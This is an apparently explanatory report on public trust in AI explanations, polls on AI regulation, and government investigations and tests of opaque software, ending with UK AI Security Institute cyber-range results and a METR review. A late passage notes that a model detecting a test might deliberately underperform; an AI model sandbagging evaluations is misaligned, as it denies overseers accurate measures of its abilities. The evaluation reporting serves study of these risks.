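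The researchers also bought Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. One version said only that the algorithm checks moles, and about 3.3% of the people who saw it clicked on it. Another added that the algorithm compares the moles' shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, and 6.4% clicked on it. This is useful evidence from outside a questionnaire, but people who click on an advertisement may not trust the app's diagnosis.

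These experiments show that people overrate their understanding of human decisions, but not that they are wrong to ask more of an algorithm. People can be held to account for their decisions without anyone understanding how their brains work. A defendant's lawyer can question a probation officer in court, a higher court can overturn a judge's decision, and a doctor who keeps making bad decisions can lose her licence. NatCen reports that 65% of the public would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal to a human, and 61% if they could find out how it makes decisions.

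The reason someone gives for a decision can be a fair guide to what they will do next, even if it is a poor account of how they decided. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. But when the researchers later asked people to choose again, they tended to pick the face they had defended. Other people also hold someone to the reasons they give. They will complain, for example, if a recruiter rejects one applicant for lack of experience and hires another with even less. An explanation that software generates for a lender's model does not constrain the model's later decisions in this way, although a regulator could hold the lender to it.

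This advantage disappears if officials can blame the machine. When Stanford's hospital put administrators ahead of front-line staff for Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". Nussberger and colleagues point out that it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society could lose out if it holds accurate algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate humans. Young, who reviewed the research for the British Psychological Society, replied that much depends on whether the algorithms are more accurate, and that good evidence of this would do more to persuade sceptics. The illusion is as good a reason to hold recruiters and judges to stricter standards as it is to relax the standards for software.

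### What explanations do to trust

Governments often promise transparency to gain trust, which can mean giving people access to an algorithm or explaining its decisions. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested the two separately. Participants read about either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official involved, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Fang and colleagues in 2025. They also found that explanation raised trust, but that access mattered too.

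The content of an explanation may matter less than whether one is given. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of software that the Dutch police use to give the public automated recommendations. In two experiments with more than 1,700 people, they tested several kinds of explanation, covering the procedure, the grounds for the recommendation, or what the person should do to get the result they wanted. Every kind raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may respond to a government's effort to explain, whatever the content of the explanation.

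In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested explanations that contained no information in an app that recommended meals. These earned about as much trust as real explanations, though the study was very small, with 30 participants. Misleading explanations have also increased trust. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani gave law students explanations of a bail model that relied on race and gender. Students were much more willing to trust the model when the explanation left out race and gender and mentioned related factors instead.

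Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available made people feel they understood an algorithm, which could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. They studied consumers, not people with a legal right to an explanation, but such a right could plausibly reassure many people who never use it.

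Even an accurate and complete explanation can make a model's mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some could see exactly how the model calculated a price, while others saw only the result. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow them more closely. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. A government that publishes a model's workings so that officials can catch its errors should test whether this helps them do so.

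In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on whether interpretability raises trust as mixed. One possible reason is that the studies put people in different positions. Someone who has been refused a visa wants to know whether officials treated them fairly, and an explanation is a sign of respect, while someone estimating apartment prices mostly wants a good estimate. Whatever the reason for the mixed results, a rise in trust is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

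### Telling people that nobody knows

All these experiments gave people an explanation or let them think they could have one. A government that is honest about frontier AI would have to say that nobody can fully explain it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, come close to testing how people react to such news. They asked about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each, participants read one of five descriptions:

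- human officials do the work, slowly and with some mistakes
- an AI does it and brings benefits such as speed and consistency
- an AI brings the same benefits, but the government has come to depend on it
- an AI brings the same benefits, but its decisions are very hard to challenge
- an AI brings the same benefits, but nobody knows how it decides

When people read only about the benefits, they trusted government half a point more than when they read about human officials. But their sense of losing control over important decisions was also stronger, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

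Reading that nobody knew how the AI made its decisions had a much larger effect. The feeling of lost control averaged 5.43, compared with 4.14 for human officials and about 4.5 for the benefits description alone, so the added paragraph accounts for roughly 0.9 points. Trust in government was also lower than with human officials, despite the benefits. About two-thirds of those who read about any of the three problems wanted the state to use less AI.

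But that paragraph described more than opacity. In the tax version, participants also read that the manufacturer refused to reveal how it had trained the AI, supposedly to protect trade secrets, and that critics suspected the AI of favouring the wealthy. They could have been reacting to the secrecy or the unfairness. The other two problems, dependence and decisions that are hard to challenge, increased the feeling of lost control by almost the same amount. Perhaps any serious bad news about the AI would have had a similar effect.

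A preliminary test with 301 people suggests that they took in the particular message. Compared with those who read about human officials, those who read that nobody knew how the AI decided agreed more strongly, by a full point, that it is difficult to scrutinise how the government reaches its decisions. But Wuttke and colleagues did not ask whether people wanted stricter rules for AI companies, so their experiment cannot show whether opacity increases support for regulation.

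A cleaner experiment would describe the same chatbot to everyone. One group would read that the company knows how the chatbot works but refuses to say. A second would read that the company has published everything it knows and still cannot explain the chatbot's answers. A third would read nothing about explanations. The researchers would then ask separately whether people trust the company, want an investigation and want stricter control.

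Earlier studies of other hazards give some idea of how people might react when a company admits it cannot explain its chatbot. Participants in Eiser and White's nuclear experiment trusted managers more when they were open, even about mistakes, so a company would probably lose less trust by admitting this than by hiding it. But the students in Slovic's study saw a small accident as a more serious warning when the hazard seemed poorly understood. People might therefore think better of the company for its openness and still be more likely to demand an investigation when the chatbot hurts someone.

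## Surveys on who should control AI, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters often ask people whether they want stricter rules for AI, a question Wuttke and colleagues did not ask. Large majorities want governments to regulate AI, but many of the same people doubt that governments can do it well.

### Demand for regulation and doubt about regulators

Four American polls from 2026 illustrate both views. Two are university polls, reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey.

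| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Which party would handle AI better? | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% trust neither |
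| Annenberg | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 US adult citizens | Has the government done too much or too little to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 5,119 US adults | How confident are you that the US government can regulate AI effectively? | 67% have little or no confidence |

Many people must want safety standards despite doubting government regulation. If the same 100 people had answered the Quinnipiac and Pew questions in these proportions, 86 would back safety standards and 67 would have little or no confidence in government regulation. At most 14 of those 67 could be people who do not back the standards, so at least 53 would hold both views.

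This calculation is only illustrative. The pollsters interviewed different people about seven months apart, and someone who wants "independent" standards may not want the government to write them. The Annenberg and Pew polls are a better match because both asked about the government and began on the same day. Their figures of 65% and 67% imply that at least 32% of people think the government has done too little and doubt that it can regulate effectively. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 44% of people would hold both.

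People can want the government to regulate AI and still doubt that it will do the job well. Some may also have lost confidence in the government because it has done so little about AI.

Doubt also depends on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in government regulation of AI. On the same question in February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Most supporters of the president's own party were doubtful both times, so a change of president would probably not restore confidence.

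The demand for regulation is less partisan. In the Annenberg poll, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. So did 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier surveys and found both views in the United Kingdom as well. In 2023, 60% of people there thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% thought it was doing too much, while 68% had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively. The review also points to a reason for the doubt. About two-thirds of people in the United Kingdom and the United States believed that regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. They doubted the regulators' competence, which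 is part of trustworthiness, and not just their motives.

Demand for regulation seems to have grown since then. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) wanted new rules. Longer-term trends are harder to establish because Dreksler and colleagues found no US survey that had asked a comprehensive set of questions about AI over many years.

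### A seven-country experiment

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a *conjoint experiment* with 14,239 people in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In this kind of experiment, people choose between packages of features that vary at random. Researchers can then estimate the effect of each feature, whereas a question about one rule cannot show which part of it people care about.

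Each person was shown nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs on each of the workplace, policing and warfare, and had to choose the proposal they preferred in each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

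People chose a proposal 12.5 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They chose it 2.9 points more often when it came from government rather than firms, and 2.9 points more often when it was international rather than national. Added together, these effects imply that people would choose an international safety proposal from governments about 59% of the time and a national innovation proposal from firms about 41% of the time.

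The effects look smaller than they are because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the aim could not influence those choices. When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, the results imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time. By the same calculation, people were close to evenly divided on who should write the regulation, choosing government over firms only about 52 or 53% of the time.

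The table shows each feature's advantage in percentage points. A negative figure means people preferred the alternative, and brackets mark differences that are not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
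| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to technology firms, and people in South Africa and India had no significant preference between firms and government. Chinese respondents most strongly preferred government, but they wanted national rather than international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers have less reason to want international control.

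The paper's summary that people everywhere put safety first is too strong for China and India, where the preference for safety is statistically significant only when the responses are unweighted. The Indian estimate is also rough because few Indians with little education took part, so their answers were weighted up to 17 times as heavily as the average answer.

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, and whether it "requires regulation". The average answer on regulation was 5.28 on a seven-point scale and above the midpoint in every country. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than otherwise similar people who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

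Trust in government did not predict support for regulation. People with high trust scored 0.12 points higher than similar people with low trust, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the upper end of the confidence interval was below 0.3 points. However, people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for putting government in charge rather than firms. Distrust therefore seems to make people look for a different regulator without reducing how much regulation they want.

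In the same survey, people who considered AI's consequences for society unpredictable more strongly preferred safety over innovation, but they were no keener on regulation in general. The correlation between perceived unpredictability and support for regulation was −0.07. This resembles the older research on hazards, in which dread predicted a desire for strict control much better than scientific ignorance did.

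Unpredictable consequences differ from opacity, since someone might have no idea how AI will affect jobs and still believe that its developers understand it perfectly. Lundgren and Tallberg also did not vary predictability at random, so people who find AI unpredictable may differ in other ways that explain their preference for safety.

The researchers conclude that government policy is "systematically misaligned" with what citizens want, and that the American approach fits public preferences worst. For the United States, the evidence for this is good on safety but weak on the other two features, on which Americans had small preferences or none. Some of the gap may reflect who makes policy. Compared with people who had none of these characteristics, people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety and an 8.6-point stronger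 preference for government over firms.

### Trust in different countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%.

Six countries were in both the conjoint experiment and the Ipsos survey. Trust in government was 31% in the United States, 39% in Great Britain, 48% in Brazil, 49% in Germany, 55% in South Africa and 65% in India. Americans and Britons had a significant preference for government over firms as the regulator of AI, but South Africans and Indians did not. If trust in government determined this preference, it should have been strongest in India and South Africa.

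A likely reason is that people were comparing government with technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people generally trusted these companies more than their government, especially in India and South Africa. Someone who trusts the government a fair amount may still prefer a company they trust more. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that high trust in government does not guarantee a preference for government control.

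The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, found a similar pattern when it surveyed people in 2025 about what they expected from government agencies' use of AI. People who trusted their government were more optimistic, but people in high-trust countries were not more optimistic overall. In Norway, for instance, more than 40% of people expected none of the six good outcomes the survey asked about.

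Across the OECD, 35% expected none of the six. People were more confident that AI would improve services (43%) and cut costs (42%) than that governments would be open about how and where they use it (34%). They were almost evenly split on whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas, with 37% confident and 36% not. The strongest predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. This could mean that good regulation makes people more comfortable with AI in public services, though people who like their government may rate it highly on both.

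In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, which Stanford HAI summarises, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU had already passed a broad AI law, but the survey cannot show whether that is why people trusted it more.

### Independent experts and the final say

People who doubt the government rarely want companies to regulate themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of large technology companies crosses party lines.

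Navigator Research asked Americans whom they would trust to regulate AI, and independent experts outside both government and the industry came first. This may help to explain why "independent safety standards" did so well in the Quinnipiac poll. Similarly, in 1830 the Franklin Institute's committee wanted boiler research done by a body whose motives nobody could suspect.

Most people seem to accept that the government should have the power to force a company to withdraw a model, which experts cannot do. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults in which 89% wanted independent experts to review the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system found to pose a risk. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% said the government should generally have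 the final say, 16% said the company should, and 35% were unsure.

These answers are consistent if people want outside experts to judge whether a model is safe and the government to enforce those judgments. This is an inference, because no question in the survey offered that combination. That arrangement would also leave open who chooses and pays the experts, which mattered a great deal when steamboat owners paid their own inspectors.

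An older survey suggests caution about any ranking of regulators, because people could approve of more than one option and most approved of each. In October 2022, according to Dreksler and colleagues, 67% of people worldwide thought that governments and existing regulators should regulate AI, 67% said the same of an independent AI regulator, and 64% of industry. The most popular answer, at 70%, was for several of them to regulate it together.

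### How firm the answers are

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given, which researchers call *agreement bias*. This bias probably raised support for the statement that AI requires regulation, but it cannot explain the whole result. When the pollsters in that 2022 survey reversed the statement to say that AI regulation is not needed, 71% of people disagreed. Annenberg's respondents had no statement to agree with, because they chose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount".

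The conjoint experiment also avoids agreement bias by making people choose, but respondents picked the first proposal listed 55.8% of the time. Being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as being about safety did. Because the order was random, this does not distort the averages, but it suggests that many people had no strong view or were not reading closely. An attention check told respondents, at the end of a long question, which two answers to select, and 39% failed it. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

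Many people know little about the subject. When Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Yet everyone in the published results took a side on whether companies should disclose their safety tests, with 89% in favour and 11% against. This is probably because the question had no "not sure" option, so the 89% must include many people who had hardly thought about it.

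Offering respondents a "not sure" option can reduce a majority to a plurality. In a 2025 survey of all 50 US states, described by Stanford HAI, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Those who wanted more regulation still outnumbered those who wanted less, but by a much smaller margin than in the Annenberg poll. The questions also differed because the 50-state survey's was about what the government would do, while Annenberg's was about what it had done.

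Small changes in wording also affect measures of trust. Pew found that 62% of Americans had little or no *confidence* in government regulation of AI in 2024, and 67% in 2026. In spring 2025 it asked about *trust* instead, and only 47% were distrustful. Public opinion is unlikely to have swung that far and back within two years.

Some survey sponsors have an interest in the results. Demand Progress, an American campaign group, asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. The next question in the published results was whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. If respondents saw the questions in that order, the examples may have influenced their answers.

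*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, reports that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Respondents had little reason to refuse one, since the question mentioned no drawbacks and no doubt about whether the switch would work. The group's other questions were harder because they made voters choose between policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, though the group had chosen the alternatives.

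By contrast, Stanford HAI reports that in a survey by Ipsos and Google, 58% of people worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% gave priority to protecting industries through regulation. The wording matters here, because medicine is an attractive reason for innovation, while protecting industries is a much less attractive reason for regulation than protecting people. India was one of the few countries where most people chose regulation, although Indians had one of the weakest preferences for safety in the conjoint experiment. They may care more about protecting jobs and businesses than about the harms that Lundgren and Tallberg had in mind.

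Pollsters sometimes mention a drawback to make support more meaningful. Quinnipiac's question included the words "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% still said yes. Gallup also found that people preferred keeping safety rules to developing AI faster. But most Americans do not see slower development as a drawback. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. For these people, the mention of slower development may have made the standards more attractive.

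A better test would mention something people want and might lose, such as a new cancer drug or a cheaper service. The Ipsos and Google survey came closest to this, and more respondents favored innovation. The same person can want both innovation and human control. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to promoting innovation.

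AI also matters less to people than other issues do. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to give AI priority, but still place it behind inflation and the economy. A politician who ignores a majority of 66% may lose few votes if hardly anyone votes on the issue. (Whether public pressure has changed AI law is a separate question.)

These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, along with any claim that people have chosen a particular kind of regulator. The finding that more people want stricter regulation than looser regulation is much more reliable. It appears in polls by universities, news organisations and campaigners, with statements worded for and against stricter regulation, and it holds even when a third of respondents say they are unsure.

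### Few questions about explanation

Pollsters have asked much more about controlling AI than about explaining it. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. None of the questions in the table is about whether a company should be able to explain how its model works.

Survey questions about transparency usually concern disclosure. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% of people thought companies should have to disclose when a product uses AI, but such a label doesn't explain how the product behaves. Similarly, 89% of Verasight's respondents wanted safety test results published. Those results would show how often a model fails, and perhaps how badly, but not why.

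A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) asked Americans which values should guide AI research, and they favoured safety, transparency and accountability. Respondents who chose transparency could have meant an explanation of how the AI works, honest reporting of accidents or a clear notice that a chatbot is not human. The British surveys on explanation and accuracy were more specific, but they concerned decisions about people, such as refusing a loan.

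Hardly any polls have asked people about explanation, so their silence on it doesn't show that they don't care. If pollsters asked whether companies should be able to explain their models, most people would probably say yes, as they do to almost every proposed safeguard. Existing polls do show that the most common fear does not depend on opacity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A government can prosecute a criminal who uses a chatbot even if it doesn't know how the chatbot works, but it would struggle to investigate an agent that acted on its own without some account of why the agent did so.

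## Government investigations and tests of opaque software, 2010 to 2026

In 2010 the US government investigated a sudden plunge in share prices and reports of Toyotas speeding up by themselves, both of which many people blamed on software. It published findings on both within a year, but critics later found gaps in them. Governments now test AI models. The tests show what a model can do, but when a model causes damage, officials depend mostly on its developer to find out why.

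### The Flash Crash

The Dow Jones average of leading American shares was already down on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when it fell about 600 more points in five minutes. It regained most of that loss in the next 20 minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated. Their chairs noted in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) that staff had released preliminary findings within twelve days. The full report took until the end of September, because staff had to reconstruct the afternoon from enormous trading records and interviews with traders.

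Government investigators concluded that one large sale had set off the flash crash of May 6, 2010. An investor wanted to protect its shares against a fall in the market by selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index. It used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

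Under that rule, the algorithm could speed up its selling even when no new buyers had arrived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders exchange 40,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 3,600 in the next. If high-speed trading firms then start passing the same contracts back and forth, volume might double to 80,000, and the algorithm would sell 7,200. The investigators found that something like this had happened. In one 14-second stretch, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

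In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton stressed that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and buyers were already scarce when the big sale began. Within minutes, other traders spread the disruption from the futures market to shares.

The selling algorithm was simple enough for its owner to explain in a sentence, but the way many firms' programs reacted to one another was opaque. Only a regulator with access to all the firms' records had a chance of reconstructing those reactions.

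The market data company Nanex obtained the seller's trading records and objected that most of the orders placed by the seller's algorithm had waited for buyers instead of selling at whatever price was available. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with spoofing, a form of manipulation in which a trader places large orders with the intention of cancelling them. The CFTC said he had contributed to the crash, although the 2010 report had not mentioned spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016.

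Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in 2017 that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that a large sale in a nervous market probably caused it. The official account has therefore held up fairly well, but its investigators failed to report that Sarao was manipulating the market that day.

In June 2010, without waiting for the explanation, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The pause gives buyers time to return, whatever started the fall.

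### Toyota's unintended acceleration

In August 2009, a Lexus made by Toyota sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer and three of his relatives. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars to fix trapped and sticking pedals, but many people suspected the electronics. In these cars, the pedal sent signals to a computer, which opened the throttle to let more air into the engine.

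Under pressure from Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA in March 2010 to help investigate unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* sorted possible causes into fishbone diagrams, in which each suspected fault branches off a line leading to the accident. The branches covered power supply, software errors, the car's surroundings and mechanical faults. Engineers looked for evidence of each by reading Toyota's source code, running programs that search code for mistakes, exposing cars to electromagnetic interference and examining faulty pedals from owners' cars.

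NASA found "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations" in Toyotas, its lead engineer said in a US Department of Transportation statement. That left the two mechanical causes investigators already knew about, trapped pedals and sticking pedals. NHTSA also read data recorders from 58 crashed Toyotas and concluded that in most cases the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

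NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) stated that failing to find proof of an electronic cause did not mean one could not occur. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out this qualification when he announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause. British officials had similarly dropped the conditions from their statements about beef.

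Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy whose clients included lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to tell how NASA reached its conclusions. The consultancy also commissioned Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA’s Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), which tried to reproduce the study's statistics on complaints and repairs.

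A stronger challenge came from a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Oklahoma. Michael Barr, a software expert, had spent months reading Toyota's code in a guarded room. He testified in 2013 that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop part of the throttle software and leave the throttle open. NASA had believed that the main computer's memory could detect and correct such errors, but Barr said that in the 2005 Camry it could not. The jury found Toyota liable.

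Barr had shown how the software could fail, but he could not prove that it had failed in that crash, because the error would leave no trace. Mechanical faults and drivers' mistakes still seem the best explanation for most of the reported cases. NASA's work supports a claim about what its engineers searched for and did not find. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report on how AI models work internally in the same way.

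Meanwhile, NHTSA planned to require brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. Like the pause in share trading, it could control the danger even if no one established the cause. It would not help a driver who pressed only the accelerator by mistake.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

NASA's engineers could learn a lot from Toyota's code because people had written its rules, unlike those of a neural network. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the Explainable AI programme to develop systems that users could understand and sensibly trust.

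Some research teams altered neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise. Others built models with a structure simple enough to follow, and a third group fitted a simpler model to a network's answers without examining its inner workings. An intelligence analyst might then see which part of a photograph had most influenced the system's label.

David Gunning, who launched the programme, reviewed the results with three colleagues in 2021. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Reading an explanation also took effort, which could make people do worse. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong, the opposite of what happened in the apartment-price experiments. The design of the explanation therefore probably matters a lot.

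The programme mostly measured whether explanations helped people do a job. An explanation can do that without accurately describing the model's internal process. The models were also much smaller than today's frontier systems. Two years after the programme ended, governments began setting up institutes to test AI models directly.

### How government institutes test AI

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute says that it aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the government's standards agency at around the same time. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

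Both bodies rely largely on companies' cooperation. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing such an agreement, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

Evaluators who test the public version of a chatbot see only what a customer sees. Testing a version without safeguards lets them find out what the model could do if somebody got around its protections. They would need access to the model's internal activity to look for the mechanism behind its behavior.

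Evaluators begin testing hacking ability with short exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of data. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises that the AI Security Institute gave it. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

Each exercise covers only a few skills. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the exercises are often unrealistic and rarely include anyone watching for an attack. The institute therefore also builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where a model must combine many steps. One range has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Because there were only 10 attempts, its true success rate on this range could plausibly be from about 11%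 to 60%.

Model evaluations provide evidence of performance, as drug trials do. Evaluators choose a task, give the model the same tools and goal each time, and count how often it succeeds. They also read records of what it did, which can show how it solved a problem but not what happened inside the model.

### A worked example from December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from its hardest range so far, a simulated company network with stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The table gives the results for three OpenAI models, with times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

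| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute and a security company spent five months building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Its chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

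The conditions favoured the models in three ways. OpenAI had switched off their hacking safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the test does not show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company. Turning off the safeguards made sense, though, because the institute wanted to measure the models' ability. Measuring how well the safeguards work would require a different test.

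If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Because all 12 runs were on the same network, they show that the model can reliably break into that network, but are much weaker evidence of what share of other networks it could break into.

The successes are also better evidence than the failures, because a model that detects a test might perform below its ability but cannot fake breaking into a network. GPT-5.6 Sol probably failed because it lacked the ability, though its score alone is not proof of that.

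OpenAI rates both newer models "Critical" for hacking, its highest risk level, and the institute said its results supported that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. One simulated network is mainly relevant to the second condition.

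The public can conclude that the most capable models got much better at this task during 2026, and that a government body observed the improvement. But the test does not explain why GPT-6 Astra succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, or show how often such attacks would work in practice. Two British government bodies, DSIT and NCSC, had warned in June that tests in artificial settings give "a limited understanding of real-world use" (*When AI Leaves the Lab*, 2026).

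### What METR could see and could not publish

An outside evaluator can also examine a company from within. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses risks from AI, studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

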